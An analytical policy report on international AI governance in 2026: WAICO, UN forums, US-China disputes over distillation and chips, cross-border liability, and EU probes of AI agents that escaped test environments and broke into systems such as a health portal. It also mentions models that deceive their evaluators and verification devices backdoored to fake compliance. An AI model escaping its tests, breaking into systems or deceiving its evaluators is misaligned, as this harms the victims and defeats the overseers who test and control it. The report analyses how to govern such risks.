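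Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist on the BRICS group of emerging economies, analyzes the agreement in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Each member has one vote. If members cannot reach consensus, they decide by a two-thirds majority, so no country, including China, has a veto. But Sytnik points out that equal votes do not mean an equal part in preparing decisions. The headquarters is in Shanghai, the agreement does not require the chair to rotate among regions, and there is no independent scientific body. States, companies and individuals may all donate money, with no limit on any one donor's share and no compulsory public register. China could easily end up paying for most of the work and choosing much of it.

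WAICO's remit is civilian only. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body that links post-Soviet countries' communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Kazakhstan's government said its reasons for joining were to exchange good practice and narrow its technology gap, according to the legal news site zakon.kz.

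China became the first of the 38 founders to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on November 6, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Preparations for full operation were still under way then. Russia has also accepted the agreement, by a decree that took effect on November 26. Klerk.ru, a Russian business news site, reports that the agreement itself took effect the same day, but this may be a mix-up with the decree's date, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet.

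The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Kazakhstan joined it in June and signed up to WAICO a month later. Washington then drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica, though Sytnik describes it as a draft political demand, with no formal procedure for expulsion. India has joined Pax Silica and is not among WAICO's original signatories. It belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization but is not one of the nine countries named in that organization's declaration on AI, which is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Without India, a Chinese-led forum can claim to represent much of the developing world, but hardly all of it.

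| Forum | Who takes part | Main result so far | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Preliminary report | Nobody |
| Global Dialogue | All governments; companies and civil society too | Chairs' summary | Nobody |
| AI summits | Invited countries; 86 endorsed the New Delhi text | Declarations, company promises | Nobody in law |
| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Joint tests | Nobody |
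| Council of Europe convention | 20 countries and the EU as signatories | A treaty text | Nobody until five ratify |
| UN autonomous weapons talks | Members of the conference, by consensus | A decision to write rules | Not yet decided |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | A founding agreement, offers of training | Its members, on dues and procedure, once in force |
| EU | 27 countries | The AI Act | Companies that sell in the EU |

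### What governments asked for

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

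Most countries build no frontier models. A health minister in Zambia whose clinics lack radiologists has more reason to worry about going without AI than about an AI system escaping from a laboratory in California. Academics and campaigners who write to the UN about AI have often spent years studying its dangers. The ranking calls for some caution because participation was voluntary and it does not show how close the second choice came to the first. Governments that ranked safety lower did not necessarily reject it.

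Still, the difference gives negotiators something to trade. Much as the NPT offered civilian nuclear technology, an AI agreement could offer training, testing tools and computing time to governments that screened orders for synthetic DNA or helped to catch fraud gangs. China's training places and America's supply chain partnerships currently come with a different condition, as they seem designed at least partly to win friends in the competition between the two.

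Safety also depends on countries' capacity to respond to AI risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assesses how ready 24 countries were for risks from frontier models. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The report relies on public information and warns against treating the sample as a ranking, but the shortfall is believable. Even Australia, which has an AI Safety Institute, was slow to notice OpenAI's email about Medicare. In a country without such an institute, the email might never have reached anyone who understood it.

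### What numbers add

The wider forums can bring in the third countries on which some remedies depend. Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos all signed the WAICO agreement in July, and China could use the organization to press them for common evidence rules and joint raids on scam compounds. Nobody has announced such a plan, and the US government would not be there to represent American victims. The UN's crime agency, which covers both the United States and China, may be a better place for the work.

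A larger membership also helps with the weakest-link problem. A forum that includes the countries likely to build dangerous models next can spread a testing method before their developers build them. The network of institutes suits this well, since France and South Korea are members.

A wider forum can also answer Pakistan's old objection to lists of dangers drawn up by a few powers, and the UN panel's independence could help. A government deciding whether its hospitals should use a Chinese open-weight model currently hears from the vendor, from CAISI, which belongs to the US government, China's rival, and perhaps from a consultant. An assessment by the panel's 40 scientists, who come from every region, would be easier to defend in parliament.

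The wider forums may have most influence on ordinary products through standards. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, which its backers are now turning into a testing system. Companies don't have to use the standard, but a bank or a government buyer can ask for proof that a product meets it, which gives the seller a commercial reason to comply. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, saying that such standards bring credibility and access to markets.

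The people who write a benchmark also decide what counts as safe. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the ITU's testing work, and another new group, on AI in robots, also has Chinese leaders. Companies and governments from elsewhere can join, but many haven't. Arnaud Taddei of the American chipmaker Broadcom, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues have planned and organized.

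### What numbers cost

Wider forums are usually slower. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel within a week, though they took longer to set it up. The Council of Europe convention had one ratification after two years, and governments needed 13 years to agree that experts should start writing rules for autonomous weapons. The UN panel shows that a large body can move faster when it only has to report.

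The need for consensus is one limit on the wider forums. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said at the Geneva meeting that agreement among the UN's 193 members is "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that genuinely binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Instead, he expects national rules and company policies to apply to users wherever they live. This is roughly what already happens with ChatGPT. Kenyan users get safeguards that OpenAI chose and that American and European law shaped, though Kenyans had no vote on the safeguards or the laws.

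The most serious weakness of the wider forums is that most members have no frontier developer to regulate. If 160 governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, and the United States and China did not, almost nothing would change. The members of the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE, but neither the American nor the Chinese government takes part. The commission aims to widen access to AI and build trust, which are reasonable goals, but it has no power to restrain anyone.

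Countries without AI developers still have some influence as customers and hosts. A company that wants to sell to a health ministry, or build a data center near cheap electricity, can hardly refuse to explain how it will report incidents. One small country would have little chance of getting a good answer, but twenty countries that put the same clause in their contracts would have a better chance, and they would only need to agree among themselves.

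### Who gets to write the rules?

The American government objects to global rules in principle. In his November speech to APEC, Trump described AI as almost entirely positive, with a few negative sides that call for care, and said the United States would not allow measures meant to control and stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit, said there that Washington totally rejects global governance of AI. The worry behind this position is reasonable, because most UN members build no frontier models and could vote for restrictions that would mainly burden American firms while a rival quietly ignored them.

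None of the bodies above could do this to the United States. The General Assembly cannot regulate companies, treaties bind only the countries that ratify them, and the United States can block decisions in any body that decides by consensus. The objection would be strong against a world AI regulator, but nobody is close to creating one. It is weak against a panel of scientists who make no rules, though the United States voted against that too. Refusing global rules also leaves American companies facing many national ones, which is why OpenAI's Lehane wanted common standards for reporting incidents. The Trump administration created a group of countries itself, Pax Silica, so its main concern may be who leads such groups.

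China argues the opposite, that the UN should be at the center and every country should have a say. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, meaning developing countries. He has also warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets as a rebuke to American policy. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026), fears that Washington will use its talks with Beijing to push through global rules that keep other countries permanently behind, and says China only wants a fairer voice.

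This also suits China, because most UN members want access to technology, so debates there will tend to favor a country that gives its models away and complains about chip controls. Beijing has also based its new organization, WAICO, in Shanghai, and *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) notes that it is outside the UN system. WAICO's defenders reply that its agreement treats the UN as the central platform, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a natural development. Sytnik adds that the UN gives 193 countries a place to agree on principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or models. That is a fair defense of having a second organization, but it does not explain why WAICO needs no independent scientists.

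A more troubling criticism, made in Expansión's *WAICO* (2026), from Mexico, is that China's new institutions put state sovereignty above other principles, which leaves less room for international supervision when a government abuses its own people. This priority could also weaken AI safety work, because an organization that avoids judging its members is unlikely to say publicly that one of them shelters a fraud gang or has released a dangerous model. The article also warns of the risk that Chinese and American groupings will develop separate standards for safety and liability, which would encourage regulatory arbitrage.

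Many people from the Global South complain that their countries get a seat and are then ignored. At the Geneva summit, somebody asked Baerbock how the UN could offer real power over AI's rules and not just "a performative seat at the table". She spoke honestly about how nearly impossible agreement is, but did not answer the question. Earlier, countries that wanted to join the Global Partnership on AI, which now has 46 members, had to endorse principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, even though many of them had no part in writing those principles. Civil society has a similar complaint about the ITU's new commission, which has no seats for campaigners or academics.

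The UN replies that developing countries take part in the Dialogue with full standing. The chairs' summary partly supports this, since capacity-building, which governments had ranked first, is one of its main themes. But in Geneva the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Governments heard the request, but the Dialogue produced neither.

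The UN panel proposes a Global AI Fund. McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that such a fund would probably depend on money, computing power and models from the dominant technology firms. A country could build its own data centers and still run them on Nvidia chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models, gaining more AI but no more control over it. The panel concedes that countries relying on foreign systems may lose practical control of standards and safeguards, but says they can pool resources, since few could build frontier models alone. Pooling would help, though a group of poorer countries would still buy most of the parts from the same firms.

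Open-weight models can reduce this dependence, whatever their dangers. If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models, both would keep using those models, but Senegal and Indonesia would lose the only frontier-level systems they could run without permission. Neither country takes part in the talks where the two powers might decide this.

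## What stands in the way of governing these risks jointly?

The forums that include most countries have little power over frontier developers. The United States and China do have that power, but they are competing with each other. American and Chinese officials now name many of the same dangers, including AI agents that escape their test environments, but they still struggle to act together. This is partly for political reasons and partly because the law gives foreign victims few ways to hold anyone responsible.

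### Each side fears that restraint helps the other

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Several rivals backed him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Trump refused the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake America.

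Their objection concerns relative gains, meaning how much an agreement gives one country compared with its rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cap on AI capabilities is worth 5 to each government because it makes a disaster less likely, and that a month of lead is worth 1 to each. If the United States is eight months ahead and Chinese companies then catch up to the cap, the United States loses 8 and gains 5, so it refuses. If it is only three months ahead, it loses 3 and gains 5, so it might agree.

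Washington should therefore find a cap easier to accept as China catches up. The gap is already small by one measure: in March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a popular ranking, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). A country confident in its lead may be more willing to hold talks, as Kyle Chan has suggested, but talks, unlike a cap, don't require it to give anything up.

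Trump also disputes the 5. He said that "negative forces" were warning about things that won't happen, and later called the warnings a hoax. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation, without naming any, and thought that winning the race would help with the risks. If he sees almost no danger, he won't think any cap is worth losing some of the US lead, and even a Chinese promise he could verify might not change his mind.

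China has the opposite worry, that a slowdown would keep it in second place. Amodei gave it grounds for this by combining his call for restraint with proposals to block chip sales to China, restrict distillation and prevent the theft of model weights. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. On September 14 China's foreign ministry complained about threat narratives and vicious competition. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the complaint was a response to Amodei's framing and not a position on slowing down. But Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

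The most promising way around this is to start with measures that leave the race as it is. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that an alert system requires the two countries only to admit that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that such a system is easily achievable, but he doubts whether the governments would use it well and expects it to do little to reduce competition. It would help with accidents but would not give anyone more time to make AI safe.

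David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, suggested that companies worried about their unreleased models should slow down without asking permission. The challenge is fair, since no law forces them to race. But a company that stops alone loses customers to those that continue, and Amodei said one company acting voluntarily would not be enough. He promised, though, that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

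### Quarrels over distillation and chips

Governments also find it hard to cooperate on safety while each treats the other's technology policy as evidence of bad faith. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defense agency accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies said the firms had extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the firms allegedly spread their requests across cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection. According to the agencies, the firms broke the American companies' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

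China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures but offered constructive talks. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary business on behalf of private companies, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

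The Chinese comparison is weaker than it sounds because DeepSeek has expressly allowed others to distill some of its open models, while American companies forbid rivals to distill theirs. The ministry's published answer also did not address the alleged disguises. But American developers are in an awkward position too, because they trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking.

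This dispute over distillation could directly harm safety work. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation. A Chinese safety laboratory that sent an American model thousands of test questions might look like a distiller and receive altered answers, which could mislead it about how dangerous the model is. Nobody has reported such a case, but the two governments could prevent one by registering each other's testers.

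Distillation can also remove safeguards. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it could strip out guardrails meant to keep a model's answers politically neutral and truthful, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The same is probably true of refusals, since a model that learns biology from another model's answers doesn't necessarily learn when to refuse. Both countries have a reason to care about that, regardless of who owns the answers.

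On November 16 the Commerce Department opened another dispute by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. Washington already limited direct sales, so these companies had been renting computing power abroad. The new rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far fewer than the many thousands needed to train a frontier model.

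The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centers by the end of 2027. It also describes how a US chip rule put at risk a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. China threatened to retaliate on November 17, and the rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

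One answer is for China to make safety promises in return for chips. The Fudan article calls chips the most easily checked test of each side's sincerity, and expects step-by-step technical consultations on them. But even permitted sales have led to disputes. In May the United States reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and China feared that someone might tamper with them on the way. Nvidia had delivered none by late May.

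Talks on AI have fared better when kept separate from disputes over technology. American and Chinese officials opened their new AI dialogue twelve days after the distillation accusation, and the presidents discussed AI three days after the chip rule. The rule may still have done some harm, since the round of talks planned for late November remains unconfirmed.

### Two systems of regulation

China's TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has published an *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* covering models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It asks developers to check safety during training. Amodei's essay listed similar dangers and called for independent evaluators inside laboratories, with continuing access to training, and checkpoints for when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. Neither the framework nor the essay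 creates a legal duty.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Rules for public generative AI services, including security assessments, filing and inspection of training data and algorithms | Export controls; general criminal and liability law; some state laws |
| Guidance or voluntary | Framework 3.0; guides on using AI agents securely | Federal framework for frontier models |
| Proposed | A guide on developing agent systems securely, out for consultation since September 18 | Evaluators inside laboratories during training |

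China's binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply mainly when a company offers AI to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then examine how the company trained the model, but independent evaluators have no right to stay in the laboratory during training. The rules also cover what chatbots may say, including about politics. A joint definition of a safe model would have to exclude these speech rules, because otherwise an American model could fail by answering accurately about Tiananmen Square.

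The United States has no general federal law on how companies train frontier models. Trump says the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and in June it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. California's 2025 law goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office, though they can still refuse evaluators access.

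Differences between Chinese and American law matter because each government has to carry out a joint agreement through its own law. Suppose China and the United States agreed that a company must stop training any model that deceives its testers. A Chinese developer that had not yet launched a service might fall outside the binding rules, and American officials would have no clear right to inspect a laboratory. Both governments would need new laws, and only China could pass them quickly.

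Countries would find it easier to agree only on the warning sign and each choose their own response. Zhao describes triggers that depend on what a model can do, not on who built it or how rich the company is. China could tie such a trigger to its filing system, while the United States could use evaluators in laboratories. Neither government would have to copy the other's bureaucracy, but each would still have to trust the other's test results.

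### Companies, copies and computers that neither government fully commands

Private companies would have to do most of the work under an agreement between two governments. Harjani counts their absence among the main gaps in the talks. Even a willing company may not know what to report. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for AI, said companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

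Financial pressure affects companies on both sides. Zhipu and MiniMax have already listed their shares, and Moonshot is reportedly preparing to do so in Hong Kong. Zhao points out that the need to show investors growth makes companies release products sooner, while a shortage of cash may lead them to postpone training. Altman said in September that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Governments can't rely on such decisions. A domestic legal duty to report incidents would do more, because it would also bind companies whose chief executives are less worried.

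Open-weight releases are harder to govern because the developer loses control of each copy. Zhao says that publishing weights may not count as offering a public service in China, so the main Chinese rules may not apply. The United States also has few rules for them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November chip rule abolished a Biden-era export control on model weights. The Trump administration had never enforced that control, which did not cover published weights.

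After an open model is published, regulators can still supervise the businesses that run copies of it. A health ministry, for example, could require clinics to test any open model they use, whoever trained it. This would catch careless users but not a terrorist with a private server, so for the most dangerous abilities, the only good time to intervene is before the model is published.

Data centers in third countries involve governments that have no part in the talks. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the American rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. A Malaysian company that bought its chips legally could need American permission to start renting many of them to a Chinese customer. China calls this long-arm jurisdiction.

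Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit, roughly $90 billion, in data center investment since 2021. Shares in two Malaysian companies involved in the data center boom fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Singapore began asking Washington how legitimate businesses could keep their access.

The legal basis for the rule is also uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it supported a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department can impose every part of the rule, and a court might decide that it cannot.

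Data center owners could help with AI safety because they know who is renting enough chips to train a powerful model. The American rule already pushes them to check their customers, but its purpose is to keep Chinese companies out, which gives those companies a strong incentive to hide their identity by renting through intermediaries. A safety rule would probably work better if Malaysia or Singapore asked every large customer the same questions, including American ones, and shared worrying answers with both the United States and China.

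### Agreements that depend on who is in office

The talks begun in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of American president, and the new ones depend heavily on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, but he has only two years left in office. The trade truce also expires in January, soon after a new Congress takes office. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told The Straits Times that Democrats were signaling they would press for stricter chip controls.

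Bessent became the administration's main voice on AI talks with China partly because Sacks left his White House post in March. Bessent also pushed through the November chip rule, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Chinese officials may therefore suspect that he treats AI safety and chips as parts of one negotiation.

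American policy can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with China's conduct. WilmerHale sees the Treasury's role in writing the chip rule as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy under Biden, traces the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang. Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had just resigned as head of Nvidia after a personal scandal. If Doshi is right, the controversy upset an understanding between the two governments within days.

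The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Sun, who would judge the summits by whether they build institutions that can settle disputes without a president stepping in. For AI, that could mean permanent staff at both ends of the incident channel and a yearly review that goes ahead whoever is in office. The 2014 rules for military encounters at sea and in the air have lasted through three changes of American president. But China suspended the review meetings in 2022, so permanent staff make talks harder to abandon but can't guarantee that they continue.

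### The duty to prevent harm, and the problem of knowing

A state must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. The principle goes back partly to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, although the smelter belonged to a private company. Canada had agreed to the arbitration in advance, which helped the case reach a ruling.

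The 1949 Corfu Channel case may be a better guide for AI. Two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them online. The UN's norms for cyberspace include a version of it, but those norms are voluntary. In 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not found enough evidence of state practice to treat the duty as a general legal obligation. The United States has the most frontier AI developers, and this duty is the rule that foreign victims would most want to use against it.

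A duty that depends on knowledge also lets a government avoid responsibility by not asking its companies questions. Nobody has suggested that the American government knew about the Medicare breach in June, so Australia would have had a weak case. After OpenAI's disclosures that summer, Washington would find it harder to call a similar escape unforeseeable. A mandatory domestic reporting rule would help victims by removing the excuse of ignorance, but that may be one reason governments hesitate to adopt it.

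### Who did it, and does a state answer for it?

Investigators first have to establish which people or machines caused an incident. Lawyers then have to show that a state is responsible for them, and they can fail even with excellent technical evidence. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is generally responsible for the conduct of private people only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own.

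The International Court of Justice applied a demanding version of this test in 1986. The United States had paid, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support broke international law, but that the United States was not responsible for the rebels' own abuses because it had not been shown to have effective control of the operations in which those abuses occurred.

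By this standard the September distillation charge would be a weak legal claim even if it were entirely true, because the agencies alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which falls well short of controlling them. Breaking a company's terms of use is also usually a private dispute. Washington can impose sanctions without proving a case in court, but China can then dismiss the evidence as political.

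OpenAI's agents are even further from meeting the test, since no government directed them and their operators did not want the break-ins. The Corfu Channel approach avoids much of this difficulty. If states accepted a duty to warn others about dangers they knew of on their territory, a victim could complain that it had not been warned without first proving who was behind the attack.

### Who pays?

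Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally deletes the records of a clinic in Perth. An Australian court would probably apply Australian law, because the damage happened there. The clinic would still have to use logs on the company's servers to identify the agent, and perhaps to show that the company had been careless. If the clinic won, no treaty would require an American court to enforce the judgment, although many state laws would allow it.

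Liability becomes harder to settle when more companies are involved. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models, and the chatbot gives patients bad advice. The local firm may be liable, but it is legally unsettled whether Meta would owe anything. If the local firm has no money, patients may get no compensation.

Tran looks for answers in fields that have faced similar problems, such as nuclear power and vaccines. Under strict liability, the victim must show that the system caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Liability channeling directs every claim to a single party, usually the operator. A pooled fund pays victims when no single company can, or when they can't find out which company was responsible. Insurers have begun to cover chatbot errors, and that coverage could expand for small harms that are easy to count. Market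 crashes and attacks on power grids are much harder to insure.

Strict liability seems best suited to agents that a developer runs on its own servers, since the developer can monitor them and afford to pay. It fits open-weight models badly, because a university that gave away a model could face claims from thousands of strangers who altered it, and might stop publishing even harmless models. Tran also asks why taxpayers should insure a private technology whose benefits are less clearly public than those of vaccination.

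Nuclear power shows how an international compensation system can fail. Countries had agreed on two conventions for nuclear liability by 1963, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. The Soviet Union paid nothing to foreign victims, and governments such as West Germany's compensated their own farmers. An AI compensation treaty without the United States and China would likewise not cover harm that AI systems from those countries caused abroad.

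Domestic law may do more than joint governance in the meantime. Sacks thinks American AI companies already face a massive risk of product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and suspects that this helps explain their calls to slow down. The EU's revised product liability law covers software sold from December 9, 2026. When the manufacturer is outside Europe, the law lets injured people claim compensation from an importer or representative in Europe, so they don't have to sue abroad.

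### The EU acts alone

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is trying to govern American developers without waiting for Washington, but it needed legal powers to do so. By May, its officials had met Anthropic four or five times about the Claude Mythos model without getting access to it, while OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its own models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Commission's new powers took effect in August and that it sent its first formal requests for information on the 29th. About ten companies, some of them Chinese, received questions on safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

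On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on agents that had escaped from tests, including the number of incidents and which ones had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that her officials lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. Both companies replied by November 24. On December 4 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January.

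The companies have a serious legal defense, because the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt whether the law covers these incidents. A Commission official argued that the exemption ends once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission could also rely on the Act's separate duties for developers of the riskiest models, which KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains include reducing risks that arise during development.

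If the companies won, the EU could fine a developer for failing to monitor a chatbot sold in Paris, but perhaps not for an unreleased model that hacked into a hospital there. That would be a strange result for a safety law, and legislators would probably have to amend it.

Acting alone could also provoke the United States. Trump has often accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and he might respond to a fine with tariffs. The Commission can partly rebut this accusation by pointing to the Chinese firms it has questioned. Its authority is also limited, since it can act on an agent that takes over a German wiki but not on a break-in at an Australian health portal.

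## How could states share information and check promises without helping a rival?

Governments must share information to act together on AI risks, but the facts that would prove that a danger exists or a safeguard works often help a rival too. If the United States wanted to convince China that a new model could help someone make a toxin, the best evidence would be the model's answers, which are also instructions for making the toxin.

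Explaining an AI failure to a rival can reveal secrets that have nothing to do with AI. In spring 2026, American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to CNN's account in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. China would have wanted to know about the mistake, but an analyst had given the chatbot secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, so a full explanation would have revealed to Beijing what American agencies could intercept.

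### Which kinds of cooperation leak least

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses joint safety research for four risks. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than oneself. It could expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. It could also let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

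Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of work and found two of them better suited to cooperation between rivals. One is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because the partners mostly write down what both already know. The other is research on verification, where an inspector only has to confirm or refute a claim the other side has already made. Both carry risks. Countries push their own companies' interests in standards bodies, and a partner who helped design a monitoring device could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying people to find flaws.

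Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations seem riskier. A computing cluster for safety research can also train weapons software. To find out the worst a model can do, testers must draw out its full abilities, and the techniques they use can also make models more capable. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, helped testers but also improved the models' performance on many tasks.

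Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. None of them lists a Chinese institution, so a Chinese ranking of the risks might differ. They don't advise against joint evaluations, but their result is inconvenient for Washington and Beijing because Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models, which falls in one of the riskier areas.

The table ranks what two rivals might exchange, from least to most dangerous. The order is a judgment, and a notice about a military system could easily rank as the most dangerous.

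| What they exchange | What a rival could learn | How to limit the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Almost nothing | Publish them |
| Incident notices | That a system with some ability exists, and which defenses failed | Leave out the model's size and methods |
| Test procedures | Ways to get more out of a model | Describe how to run a test, without the dangerous questions |
| Data on attackers | How a company spots them, and names a government might misuse | Share methods before names |
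| Evaluation results | How far ahead a developer is | Report only whether a model crossed an agreed threshold |
| Access to a model | Much of the model's ability, through distillation | Test only published models |

According to China Daily, Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing" at the October discussion at Brookings. The two governments would begin with limited information, including incidents that are already public, and settle detailed disclosure rules later. For example, they could exchange findings on the Hugging Face break-in without revealing much. In China, Shen Yi of Fudan University took a position close enough to Chan's to give the governments a starting point. He told Global Times that cooperation need not involve core algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

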